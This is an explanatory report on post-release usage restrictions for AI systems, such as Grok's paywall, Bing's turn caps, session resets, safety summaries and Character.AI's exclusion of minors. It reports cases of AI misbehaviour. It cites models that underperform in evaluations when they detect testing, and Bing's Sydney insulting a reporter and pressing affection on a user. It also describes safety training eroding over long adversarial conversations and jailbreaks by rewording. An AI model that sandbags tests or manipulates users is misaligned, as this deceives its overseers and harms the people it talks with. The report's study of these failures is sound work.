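# Restricting how AI systems may be used after release: caps, access tiers and the comparison with drug safety programs

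## What it means to restrict the conditions of use

On January 8, 2026, the social network X limited image creation with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to users who paid for premium features. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok had posted in the nine days before the change, and estimated that at least 41 percent were sexualized images of women.

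X's decision is an example of a usage restriction, which limits who may use a released AI system, where, for what purpose, how often or for how long, without changing the model itself. The model is the trained program that turns a request into text, pictures or actions. The provider is the company that runs the model and lets others use it through an app, a website or a programming interface (API).

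A usage restriction applies after a model's release and, in its pure form, ignores the content of any one answer. Someone who has used up a daily allowance gets nothing more that day, whether the next request concerns a recipe or a weapon. Providers also have other ways to deal with a dangerous model. They can retrain it on new examples until it refuses requests it used to fulfill, which changes the model for every user. They can filter single answers with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or replies and blocks or redirects those that look dangerous. Before release, they can withhold a model altogether or show it only to a few testers.

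In practice, restricting use and changing the system overlap, since a provider that bans a purpose may need a classifier to detect when somebody pursues it. Company policies also combine the two. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' plans for severe risks. Eleven of the plans contain "deployment mitigations", but that heading covers both limits on access and changes to the model, so the count does not show how many companies are ready to restrict their users. Eight of the plans set conditions for halting deployment.

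### Why risks appear after release

An AI system already in use may need restrictions because testing does not catch every danger. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, attributes the risks that appear later to dangers that the tests missed and dangers that arise when someone improves a model after its release.

There is now a good deal of evidence that tests miss problems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in the world. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.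 Test designers also cannot foresee every phrasing. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by rewording a harmful request, which is a simple jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards).

O'Brien and colleagues also worried in 2023 that a deceptive model might infer it was being evaluated and behave well until the test ended. Researchers have since observed part of this. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, and that models in experiments have scored lower in evaluations than elsewhere.

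Some dangers depend on what people decide to do with a system. Conger and colleagues found that Grok generated 311,762 images in the nine days before a surge began on December 31, when Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini that the chatbot had made. Over the next nine days, it generated about fourteen times as many. Testers can establish in a laboratory that a model is able to undress a person in a photograph, but they can hardly predict that millions of requests to do so will arrive in one week.

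A model's abilities can also grow after release. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent, able to carry out tasks in many steps, once a developer connects it to a web browser, a memory and a loop that feeds its output back to it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists such scaffolding among the ways capability now moves from training to use, along with letting a model spend more computing power on each answer. By Ansari's account, an ability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24, a hundredth as much, in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. Loosening a restriction can have the same effect. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of prompts it allows per hour. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes become practical, and criminals and political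 saboteurs start using them. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers.

Providers therefore need to keep monitoring their systems after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes post-deployment assessment as comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis. Medicine has a much older counterpart, postmarketing surveillance, which involves collecting and analyzing reports and data on harms after a product is on the market.

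### Five classes of deployment correction

O'Brien and colleagues use the term "deployment corrections" for the measures a provider can take after release. They list twenty, in five classes, as part of an incident response procedure that borrows from cybersecurity.

User-based restrictions limit who can use a system. A provider can block people who have misused it or allow only users on an approved list, as X did when it restricted image creation to paying subscribers. Many providers set access tiers, which are levels of permission, often tied to an identity check, that determine which models or functions a user gets.

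Access frequency limits restrict how much a system may be used, usually through a rate limit, which is a maximum number of requests or amount of text per account in a given period. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that X had introduced the image feature free of charge with daily limits. A limit per account does little when many people take up a use at once, because it doesn't cap the number of accounts. O'Brien and colleagues therefore include caps on the total number of users and on the number of applications that outside developers may build on a model.

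Capability or feature restrictions remove or weaken a function. One example is a smaller context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including the conversation so far). Another is a session cap, which limits the number of turns (a user message and the system's reply) in one conversation before the user must start a new one. X added a capability restriction a week after the paywall. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that the new measures were meant to prevent the chatbot from undressing images of real people for any user.

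Use case restrictions prohibit using a model for certain purposes. O'Brien and colleagues discuss bans on high-stakes applications, such as self-driving cars, where a model failure could do great harm. In a smaller case, Google removed its AI-written search summaries for two queries about the normal range of liver tests after *The Guardian* found some of the feature's health information misleading, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). The summaries continued for other searches, and IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded versions of the two queries could still bring them up.

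Finally, shutdown withdraws the model entirely. Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because the model generated fabricated information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that other products had little time to become dependent on it. They expect companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more customers build on them, which is partly why they propose the milder classes.

The scheme covers more than usage restrictions. Limits by user, frequency and use case fit the definition, as do session caps, smaller context windows and the removal of individual functions. Shutdown fits when it is partial or temporary, so that the provider can bring the system back under new conditions. Output filtering and retraining, which O'Brien and colleagues class as capability restrictions, do not fit, because they act on individual answers or on the model.

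In another respect, the scheme is too narrow. It was designed for catastrophic risks, above all misuse and loss of control, and has no entry for a time cap, which limits total use per day or other period regardless of the number of conversations. A time cap protects the user and would fit most naturally beside the frequency limits.

The paper is also a proposal from 2023, with three hypothetical worked cases and no measurements of whether any of its twenty measures prevents harm. Ansari's newer taxonomy of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement at the stage of use partly tests feasibility. He found commercial technology in production for fifteen of them. But he counts a mechanism as ready once the underlying technology exists, and he judges that this readiness holds only if the company cooperates and users have low to medium skill. He assesses what providers can switch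 on, not how it affects the number of injuries, frauds or fake images. Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of current post-deployment measures limited.

### Exposure and hazard

A hazard is the capacity to do damage. Exposure is how many people encounter the hazard, how often and in what circumstances. Most usage restrictions reduce exposure but leave the hazard unchanged, which was the main complaint about the Grok paywall. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert interviewed in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), objected that the paywall placed no "meaningful limitations" on the model itself.

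Restrictions on use can reduce expected damage in three ways. If people use a system N times in a month, a share p of those uses does harm, and each harmful use does damage s on average, the expected damage for the month is roughly N × p × s. Rate limits and caps lower N. Access tiers and blocklists aim to lower p by keeping out the people most likely to misuse the system, and bans on high-stakes applications aim to lower s.

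For harms that add up, such as fake images, cutting use by 90% removes 90% of the damage, provided that the share of uses that are harmful and the average damage from each harmful use stay the same. But a limit that annoys everybody may drive off casual users first and leave the determined ones, so that a larger share of the remaining use is harmful.

Restricting use helps much less when a harm needs to happen only once to be catastrophic. Suppose, as an invented example, that each use has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and people use the system ten million times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance per use and N is the number of uses, or more than 99.99 percent. Cutting use by nine tenths lowers it only to 63 percent. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point without numbers. A provider can disable the account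 of someone who has obtained the design of a pathogen, they note, but if the design is already circulating, the attempt to contain that incident has failed. They treat containment as a way to gain time for remediation, the slower work of repairing the model.

Some restrictions reduce the hazard itself. A smaller context window limits what a model can do, and a session cap prevents faults that develop only in long conversations. Microsoft believed its Bing chatbot had such a fault when it capped sessions in 2023. Drug regulators more often face hazards they cannot remove, because a medicine has the same side effects however pharmacies dispense it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore require a safety program called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Its strictest part, the elements to assure safe use (ETASU), may require certified prescribers, tests or a patient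 registry.

### Four questions for every measure

Whether a restriction is worth having depends on four things. The first is whether it reduces harm. The second is its burden, meaning the time, function, privacy or access that legitimate users lose. The third is how people evade it, meaning how they keep using the restricted system in breach of the restriction. The fourth is displacement, which is when users move to another product, because the product they choose may be more or less safe.

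The Grok paywall shows that even the question about harm can be hard to answer. Conger and colleagues report that it cut the number of images significantly, but they counted only what Grok posted publicly on X. People could still make sexual content privately on the separate Grok app and website. The fall is good evidence that fewer such images circulated on X, which matters a great deal to the women in them, but it does not establish that people made fewer.

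The large majority of X users lost the function. Each of them who wanted only a harmless picture was a false positive, a harmless user or request that a restriction wrongly stops. X had its subscribers' card details, which in theory made offenders easier to identify, but Ajder thought they could evade this too easily by supplying false ones. Many abusers did not need to evade the restriction. Ashley St. Clair, one of the women whose photographs users altered, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. Displacement was also easy, since the Grok app still made pictures without a subscription, as Bloomberg reported. Even on X, an "edit image" button remained open to everyone, according to Gold in *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation*.

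### Why open-weight models escape

Every measure in the toolkit depends on a provider that controls users' access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models that people reach through an interface, and call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. The problem applies to open-weight models, whose makers can no longer restrict their use because anyone can download and run the files.

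According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a company that hosts a model can monitor use, impose rate limits, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model, but it loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Users can also remove the safeguards inside the model at little cost. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Bengio and colleagues add that websites hosting model files can take them down, which is a real barrier to casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already made. If someone stole a closed model's files, the company would likewise have no control over those copies.

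Open-weight models also weaken restrictions on hosted models, because people who are denied access to a hosted model can use an open one instead. How much this matters depends on how far the open models lag behind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of about three months on average, while Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models at less than a year. On either figure, restricting the most capable hosted model gives a delay of months before people can download an unrestricted model of comparable general ability.

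Restricting a convenient product can reduce harm even when substitutes exist, to the extent that its users don't switch to them. Tools for undressing people in photographs existed long before the Grok surge. Nolan reports a comparison by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that over 24 hours in January 2026 Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, while the five other leading websites averaged 79. Most of the people making such pictures on X had apparently not gone looking for a specialist site.

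## Limits on conversation length and context

To address faults that develop in long conversations, a provider can set a session cap, clear the conversation and start again (a session reset), shrink the context window, or switch off the memory that carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next. How well these measures work depends on why long conversations go wrong, and how soon.

### Why long conversations change a model's behavior

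A language model retains nothing from one turn of a conversation to the next, so each time the user writes, the chatbot's software assembles one long input from which the model generates its reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a company document on the safeguards in its search chatbot, lists the contents of that input: the user's message, the recent conversation history, the top search results and a "metaprompt" of standing instructions from the company. By the tenth turn, the history can hold nine earlier messages and nine earlier replies, while the standing instructions are the same length as at the start.

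The model's earlier replies matter as well as the user's earlier messages. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, suggest that a partial refusal or a small concession stays in the history and may encourage the model to go on conceding. There is evidence that models give way over successive turns even on neutral subjects. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) compared presenting all the possible answers to medical questions at once with presenting them one after another. On one question set, presenting them one after another lowered accuracy by 16.4 percentage points and lowered the rate at which models held to a decision not to answer by 32.4 points. Those models were abstaining because no option was right, which differs from refusing a dangerous request, but both require the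 model to keep declining to answer.

Salmani and Lewis also point to training. Developers mostly train models for safety on short, single-prompt examples and give feedback on isolated replies, and little of that training resembles the fortieth turn of an argument about medication.

Safety classifiers also do worse on long inputs. *LongGuard* (2026) tested them on inputs from about 250 to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that the share of unsafe content they caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average. Most of the drop came from harmless text diluting the unsafe content. When the researchers surrounded an unsafe passage with more and more harmless text, detection fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the same space by repeating the unsafe passage, detection fell only from about 85% to about 68%.

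The decline also varies by subject. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a test of how safely models answer children, found that replies often got worse turn by turn in conversations about family, self-harm, sexual content, health and online safety. Replies to harmless prompts mostly held steady, and some improved. A cap on every conversation therefore interrupts many that were unlikely to go wrong.

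### What each limit removes

A session cap stops the conversation history from growing past a set point. It can help the next conversation only if the software actually removes the old messages from the model's input. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The researchers put models under conversational pressure and then tried to restore their original behavior. Telling the model to start afresh, or having the user take back the false claim, worked in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and question set, and asking the model to check its own answer worked in 3. Removing, truncating or summarizing the history was far more reliable.

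With a smaller context window, users can continue a long conversation without interruption, but the oldest text gradually drops out, and some of it may be worth keeping. In the February 2023 blog post *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish*, Pike guessed that long arguments with Bing pushed Microsoft's hidden instructions out of the window. A provider can avoid that by always keeping the instructions and dropping only conversation. The opening messages would still be lost, even if they include a user saying that they are fourteen or suicidal.

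Switching off memory stops a chatbot from carrying information from one conversation to the next. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared chatbots that stored facts about their users with a version that stored nothing. Innocent memories made harmful requests more likely to succeed, mainly when the two matched in theme. For example, a stored note about money troubles could make a harmful financial request look like an understandable response to hardship. Memories on unrelated themes did not raise the success rate and sometimes lowered it. Turning memory off removes context that can make harmful requests seem justified, along with anything else the provider might have wanted the model to take into account.

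### Bing in February 2023

Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot for a limited group of testers in February 2023, and several of them soon published alarming exchanges with it. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) describes two. In one, the chatbot complained to Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien about past news coverage, called him short, overweight and ugly, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. In the other, it called itself Sydney, declared its love for Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* and insisted that he did not really love his spouse. When Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave him a detailed list of things to consider and then went back to declaring its love, as one would expect if the earlier messages were still in its input.

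Microsoft had been testing versions of Sydney for years. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reports that a user in India posted similar replies on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022. *Fortune* could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the codename of an earlier chat feature, which it began testing in India in late 2020.

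Microsoft first explained the trouble in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. According to the news site GeekWire, the post appeared the night before Roose's account. Microsoft had found the trouble in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" and suspected that it arose because the model lost track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the tone of the person provoking it. A few sessions had lasted two hours. Microsoft was considering a tool that would let users clear the context.

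On February 17, Microsoft limited testers to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, announcing the caps in a second post headed *The new Bing & Edge*. After the fifth turn, testers had to start a new topic and clear the old context by clicking a broom icon. To show that the caps would affect few people, Microsoft wrote that the "vast majority" of testers found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

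Many testers objected to the cap. In *The new Bing and Edge*, posted the following week, Microsoft attributed it to a "handful of cases", acknowledged the requests for longer chats and raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) dates a daily limit of 100 to February 24, and limits of 10 per session and 120 per day to March 8. Later in March, Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* (2023) announced limits of 15 per session and 150 per day, together with a larger context window for one of the chat modes. OnMSFT (2023) reported limits of 20 and 200 on March 28, and the June edition of the release notes announced 30 and 300.

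By then, the reset had become optional too. In May, Microsoft had added a chat history that let users return to any saved conversation. The June increase also applied to old conversations, so people could reopen those the cap had ended.

On April 2, 2024, Microsoft removed both limits for commercial customers with a license for Copilot for Microsoft 365, its assistant for office work (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft's *Features in Copilot* lists 30 turns per chat and 300 chats per day for people without that license. The cap now looks more like an incentive to buy a license than a safety measure.

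### What Microsoft measured

The two usage figures help show how much the cap restricted users, but Microsoft did not publish what share of conversations ran past 5 turns but ended before 50 messages. Many of the people asking for longer chats were probably in that range.

There is no published figure for the cap's effect on harm. Microsoft could have measured it by running the testing system described in its April 2023 document at 5, 15 and 30 turns. In that system, a program played the user in simulated conversations with Bing, and the language model GPT-4 labeled the harmful ones under guidelines that staff had checked against human judgments. The document names the cap as Microsoft's remedy for "conversational drift" but gives no result for it.

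The decline in alarming screenshots does not show what effect the conversation limits had, because Microsoft made other changes in the same weeks. Mollman notes that Bing began to end the conversation when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft was also changing the product daily and preparing a setting that let users choose the chatbot's tone.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the incidents were "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers. That comparison makes the product look more reliable than it was. If the fault appears after 15 questions, the relevant rate is incidents per long conversation, and long conversations were rare.

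The schedule of increases suggests that the cap was meant to give Microsoft time to make repairs, which is what O'Brien and colleagues expect of containment. Microsoft started at a third of the length at which it had noticed trouble, reached that length within about a month and doubled it by June. When Mehdi announced the March 8 increase, he said that engineers' progress on quality had made the company confident enough to expand testing. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the repairs or the cap was responsible for the improvement.

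### How early the decline begins

Two and a half years later, OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness in ChatGPT. *Helping people when they need it most*, published on August 26, 2025 after reports of people using the chatbot in acute crises, conceded that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but might give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period. The statement does not include how often this happens or the length at which it starts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI later found an updated GPT-5 to be more than 95 percent reliable in longer, difficult conversations.

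Salmani and Lewis measured the decline reply by reply. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled every reply safe or unsafe. In the short version, the model wrote two alternative replies at each step and the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each, which produced 2,048 conversations from one opening request. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. For the long version, they ran 2,500 separate conversations per model and request.

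Depth counts single messages, starting at 0 with the opening request. The first reply is depth 1, the user's follow-up is depth 2, and reply number k is at depth 2k − 1. Depth 11 is therefore the sixth reply, and depth 101 is the fifty-first.

| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
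| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline began around depth 3 or 4 and was steepest early on. Later in the long conversations, the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as milder, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. This is consistent with the accumulated history causing the decline, although Salmani and Lewis caution that a user can still pursue a harmful aim indirectly through a mild-looking message.

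A five-turn cap like Bing's permits replies at depths 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The first reply it blocks is at depth 11, where 39% to 62% of replies were already unsafe. The cap is of some use because it prevents the worst of the decline. To avoid the decline altogether, a provider would have to end the conversation after one or two replies, which would leave little room for conversation. Bing's later limit of 30 turns allows replies up to depth 59.

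*TAF-MED* (2026) found that safety declined even faster in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they meant to treat themselves. Models gave unsafe medical guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. More than half of the conversations that began with a safe reply turned unsafe at the second. After a safe first reply, questions that compared the user with other people drew unsafe guidance 79.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for questions about pharmacies or obtaining a drug. A cap that allowed even one follow-up question would not have prevented most of these failures.

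Salmani and Lewis present their experiment as a proof of concept, and its design limits what readers can conclude about caps. The two requests they tested cannot represent all harmful requests, and the three models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Few real users press a single demand for fifty turns. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so the figures at depth 101 include many conversations in which the model had first replied unsafely much earlier. Because the researchers ran no long, friendly conversations for comparison, they cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure.

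The single classifier is another weak point, and the direction of its error is unclear. Salmani and Lewis warn that an increasingly hostile transcript may influence its labels. But if the classifier suffers from the dilution that *LongGuard* measured, it missed unsafe replies late in the conversation and the true decline is steeper.

### When the user starts again

A cap on conversation length doesn't stop a user from starting another conversation. Bing's original limits allowed ten five-turn sessions a day. Suppose, for illustration, that a determined user has a 20% chance of extracting a dangerous answer in each session, and that the sessions are independent. The chance of getting at least one such answer in ten sessions is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A session cap therefore does little more than inconvenience someone who needs only one answer.

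A limit on conversation length is more useful where harm builds up gradually. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between chatbots and people prone to delusional thinking. They gave a language model five posts by a real Reddit user and instructed it to write in that person's style. The simulated user then talked with one of three models for 34 turns while a classifier scored how closely the language resembled posts from forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences. The scores rose steadily during the conversation for users with a history on those forums, but stayed level or fell for comparable users without one.

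If real conversations follow that pattern, ending them early and clearing the history would interrupt the rise. But both parties in the experiment were language models, so some of the rise may come from the simulated user drifting in its role. Shimgekar and colleagues make no clinical claims. A real person also remembers the last conversation after the software deletes it, and can bring the same belief to the next one. Daily time caps address that problem more directly.

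The more serious objection is that a reset deletes earlier warning signs. Imagine someone who writes about wanting to die, reaches the session cap, and opens a new chat to ask about the safe dose of a common painkiller. The question is alarming after the first conversation, but a model that sees only the new chat would have little reason not to answer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the general problem that a later request may appear benign unless the model also has the earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. A cap makes this problem more frequent because it splits one long conversation into several short ones. Switching off memory or shrinking the context window can also hide those signs from the model.

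### Carrying warnings forward

On May 14, 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier moments that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which for now cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from the general memory that personalizes ChatGPT. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use such context more carefully, for example by calming the conversation or withholding details.

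The company tested the updates on conversations designed to simulate high-risk situations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. More than 4,000 evaluations of the summaries gave average scores of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

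OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after the updates, but a safe-response rate cannot exceed 100%, so one that rose by 50% was at most two thirds beforehand. That is lower than the earlier figure of more than 95%, presumably because the new test cases were harder. The gains come from the whole set of updates, including training, and OpenAI does not report any effect on actual users.

Safety summaries burden users mainly by reducing their privacy. A session cap somewhat inconveniences everyone, whereas a safety summary affects only a few people but keeps a record of them at their most vulnerable. An average accuracy of 4.34 out of 5 also means that some summaries contain errors, and the system may treat a user who has written a crime novel or asked about a friend's depression with unexplained caution for as long as the summary lasts.

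On present evidence, this is still a better response to suicide risk than a cap alone, because it addresses the case in which a cap does the most harm. A provider could also combine the two by clearing a long conversation and passing on a short safety note. In support of this, *Reset Is Not Recovery* found that, at least for sycophancy, replacing a contaminated history with a summary restored normal behavior far more reliably than leaving the history in place.

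Another way to use the history is to score the risk of a conversation as it develops. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, address conversations in which every message looks acceptable but the whole does not, such as a forbidden procedure that a user requests in harmless-looking pieces. Their system tracks three signals after each turn. Drift measures how far the subject has moved from the user's original purpose. Accumulation measures how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about particular people or organizations, with extra weight for nearly complete profiles. The compliance trend measures whether refusals are becoming rarer. In its simplest form, the system scales each signal to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up:

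risk score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × compliance trend

A score above 0.45 triggers a warning instead of a block. The provider can also add friction, log the conversation for review or apply a stricter policy to it. Unlike a fixed cap, this approach does not restrict most long conversations.

Mishra and colleagues report mixed results, measured by AUROC, the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The simple sum scored only about 0.60 on their first benchmark of eight-turn conversations and 0.52 on a broader one. A small neural network trained on the sequence of signals scored 0.919 on 972 conversations that included human-written attacks. But the harmful and harmless conversations in that test came from different collections, so the network may have benefited from differences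 in style. When the researchers left one type of attack out of the training data and tested on it, the network's average fell to 0.647. Qwen3Guard, an existing open-weight classifier that reads full transcripts, scored 0.997 on the same 972 conversations. Those conversations had only three user messages each, too few for dilution to matter much.

Shimgekar and colleagues tried a related idea in simulations, adjusting the chatbot's replies to the user's current delusion score. With this adjustment, the scores rose much less, and the conversation could still continue for all 34 turns.

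Scoring of this kind needs conversation history, and a strict cap leaves too little of it. The compliance trend in Mishra and colleagues' system uses a default window of six turns and needs at least that many after refusals begin to weaken. A five-turn cap would end every conversation before the system could measure this trend, unless the provider carried the score over between sessions.

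## Limits on time spent, and exclusion by age

Unlike a session cap, a time limit applies across a user's conversations, because it addresses harms that build up over time, such as lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and a growing reliance on a chatbot for comfort. Anyone who sets such a limit assumes that chatbot use works somewhat like a drug dose, with less use causing less harm. Excluding minors is the most extreme application of this assumption, since it allows them no use at all.

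Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. One person described using a companion chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so their collection shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

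### From reminders to exclusion

A break reminder appears after a stretch of continuous use. In late 2024, Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbot characters created by other users, began notifying its users after an hour. OpenAI added a reminder to ChatGPT in August 2025, using a pop-up to tell users they have been chatting for a while and ask whether this is a good time to stop. Users can close the message with one button and keep chatting. Providers have nothing to enforce, because they do nothing more once the message appears.

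When a user reaches a daily time cap, chat closes until the next day. The provider counts time by account, so a user can get around the cap with a second account unless the provider can tell that both belong to the same person.

ChatGPT has a parental curfew called Quiet Hours, which lets a parent choose times when a teenager cannot use the chatbot. Parent and teenager must first link their accounts, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager later unlinks them. The curfew applies only to the teenager's linked ChatGPT account, and it protects only children whose parents have set it up.

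Exclusion depends on age alone. The provider asks for a birth date, estimates age from behavior, or checks a face or an identity document. It then blocks users it judges too young from the whole service or from the function it considers risky. They can usually appeal by proving they are adults.

### Character.AI's two hours, then none

Character.AI used both a time cap and an age exclusion within a month. By October 2025 it faced several lawsuits over harm to young users, including one over the death by suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, and the US Federal Trade Commission was examining it and six other companies. On October 29 the company announced that users under 18 would lose "open-ended" chat with its characters by November 25. Until then they could chat for two hours a day, a limit that would shrink over the following weeks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking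 to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

Teenagers lost access to only part of the app. *Character.AI*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists videos, stories and streams with characters among the functions they kept. It also describes reports that show parents a child's activity and time spent. Minors could also reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

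To identify minors, Character.AI at first estimated users' ages from the type of character they chose to talk to. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes the fuller system as an in-house model combined with outside tools such as the identity-checking service Persona.

The two-hour cap was looser than it sounds. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) cites a company figure of 75 minutes a day on average, but also quotes a founder's estimate of about two hours. On the lower figure, the typical user would never have reached the cap. It would have restricted heavy users, such as the 14-year-olds who, the paper reports anecdotally, spent more than seven hours on the site in a day. That is reasonable if the heaviest use does the most harm. The cap was also meant to make the end less sudden, but four weeks is a short time to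 wind down such a heavy habit.

According to figures in SiliconANGLE (2025), about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users stood to lose access to chat. Minors may have mattered to the service out of proportion to their numbers. Blake and colleagues studied 4,172 people on the company's official Discord server, a discussion forum that attracts its keenest users, and found that half were aged 13 to 17.

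No published study has measured what happened to the teenagers who lost access. Nobody outside the company knows how many kept chatting by passing as adults, how many moved to another companion app, or whether those who stopped slept better or felt worse. Measuring daily use before and after the cut-off and surveying the affected users would have answered part of this. The company announced the cut-off four weeks ahead, which was enough time to collect baseline data.

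On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It did not say how much of the trouble came from losing its teenage users. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case, warning that the company's limits on minors were "not compulsory, incomplete and could be circumvented" and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

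On December 2 the company named a winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered more than $32 million for the platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer is committed to the existing safety standards and that no under-18 accounts will transfer to it. The court had scheduled its hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8. If the sale closes on those terms, minors who want to return will have to register again, and the restriction will depend on the age check at registration.

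### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 1, 2026. Operators must tell any user they "know[] is a minor" that they are talking to an AI. During continuing interactions, they must also, by default, show these users a clear notification at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

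New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025, and protects users of every age. The operator must notify the user at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. Each notice must state that the user "is not communicating with a human", but need not mention a break. The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

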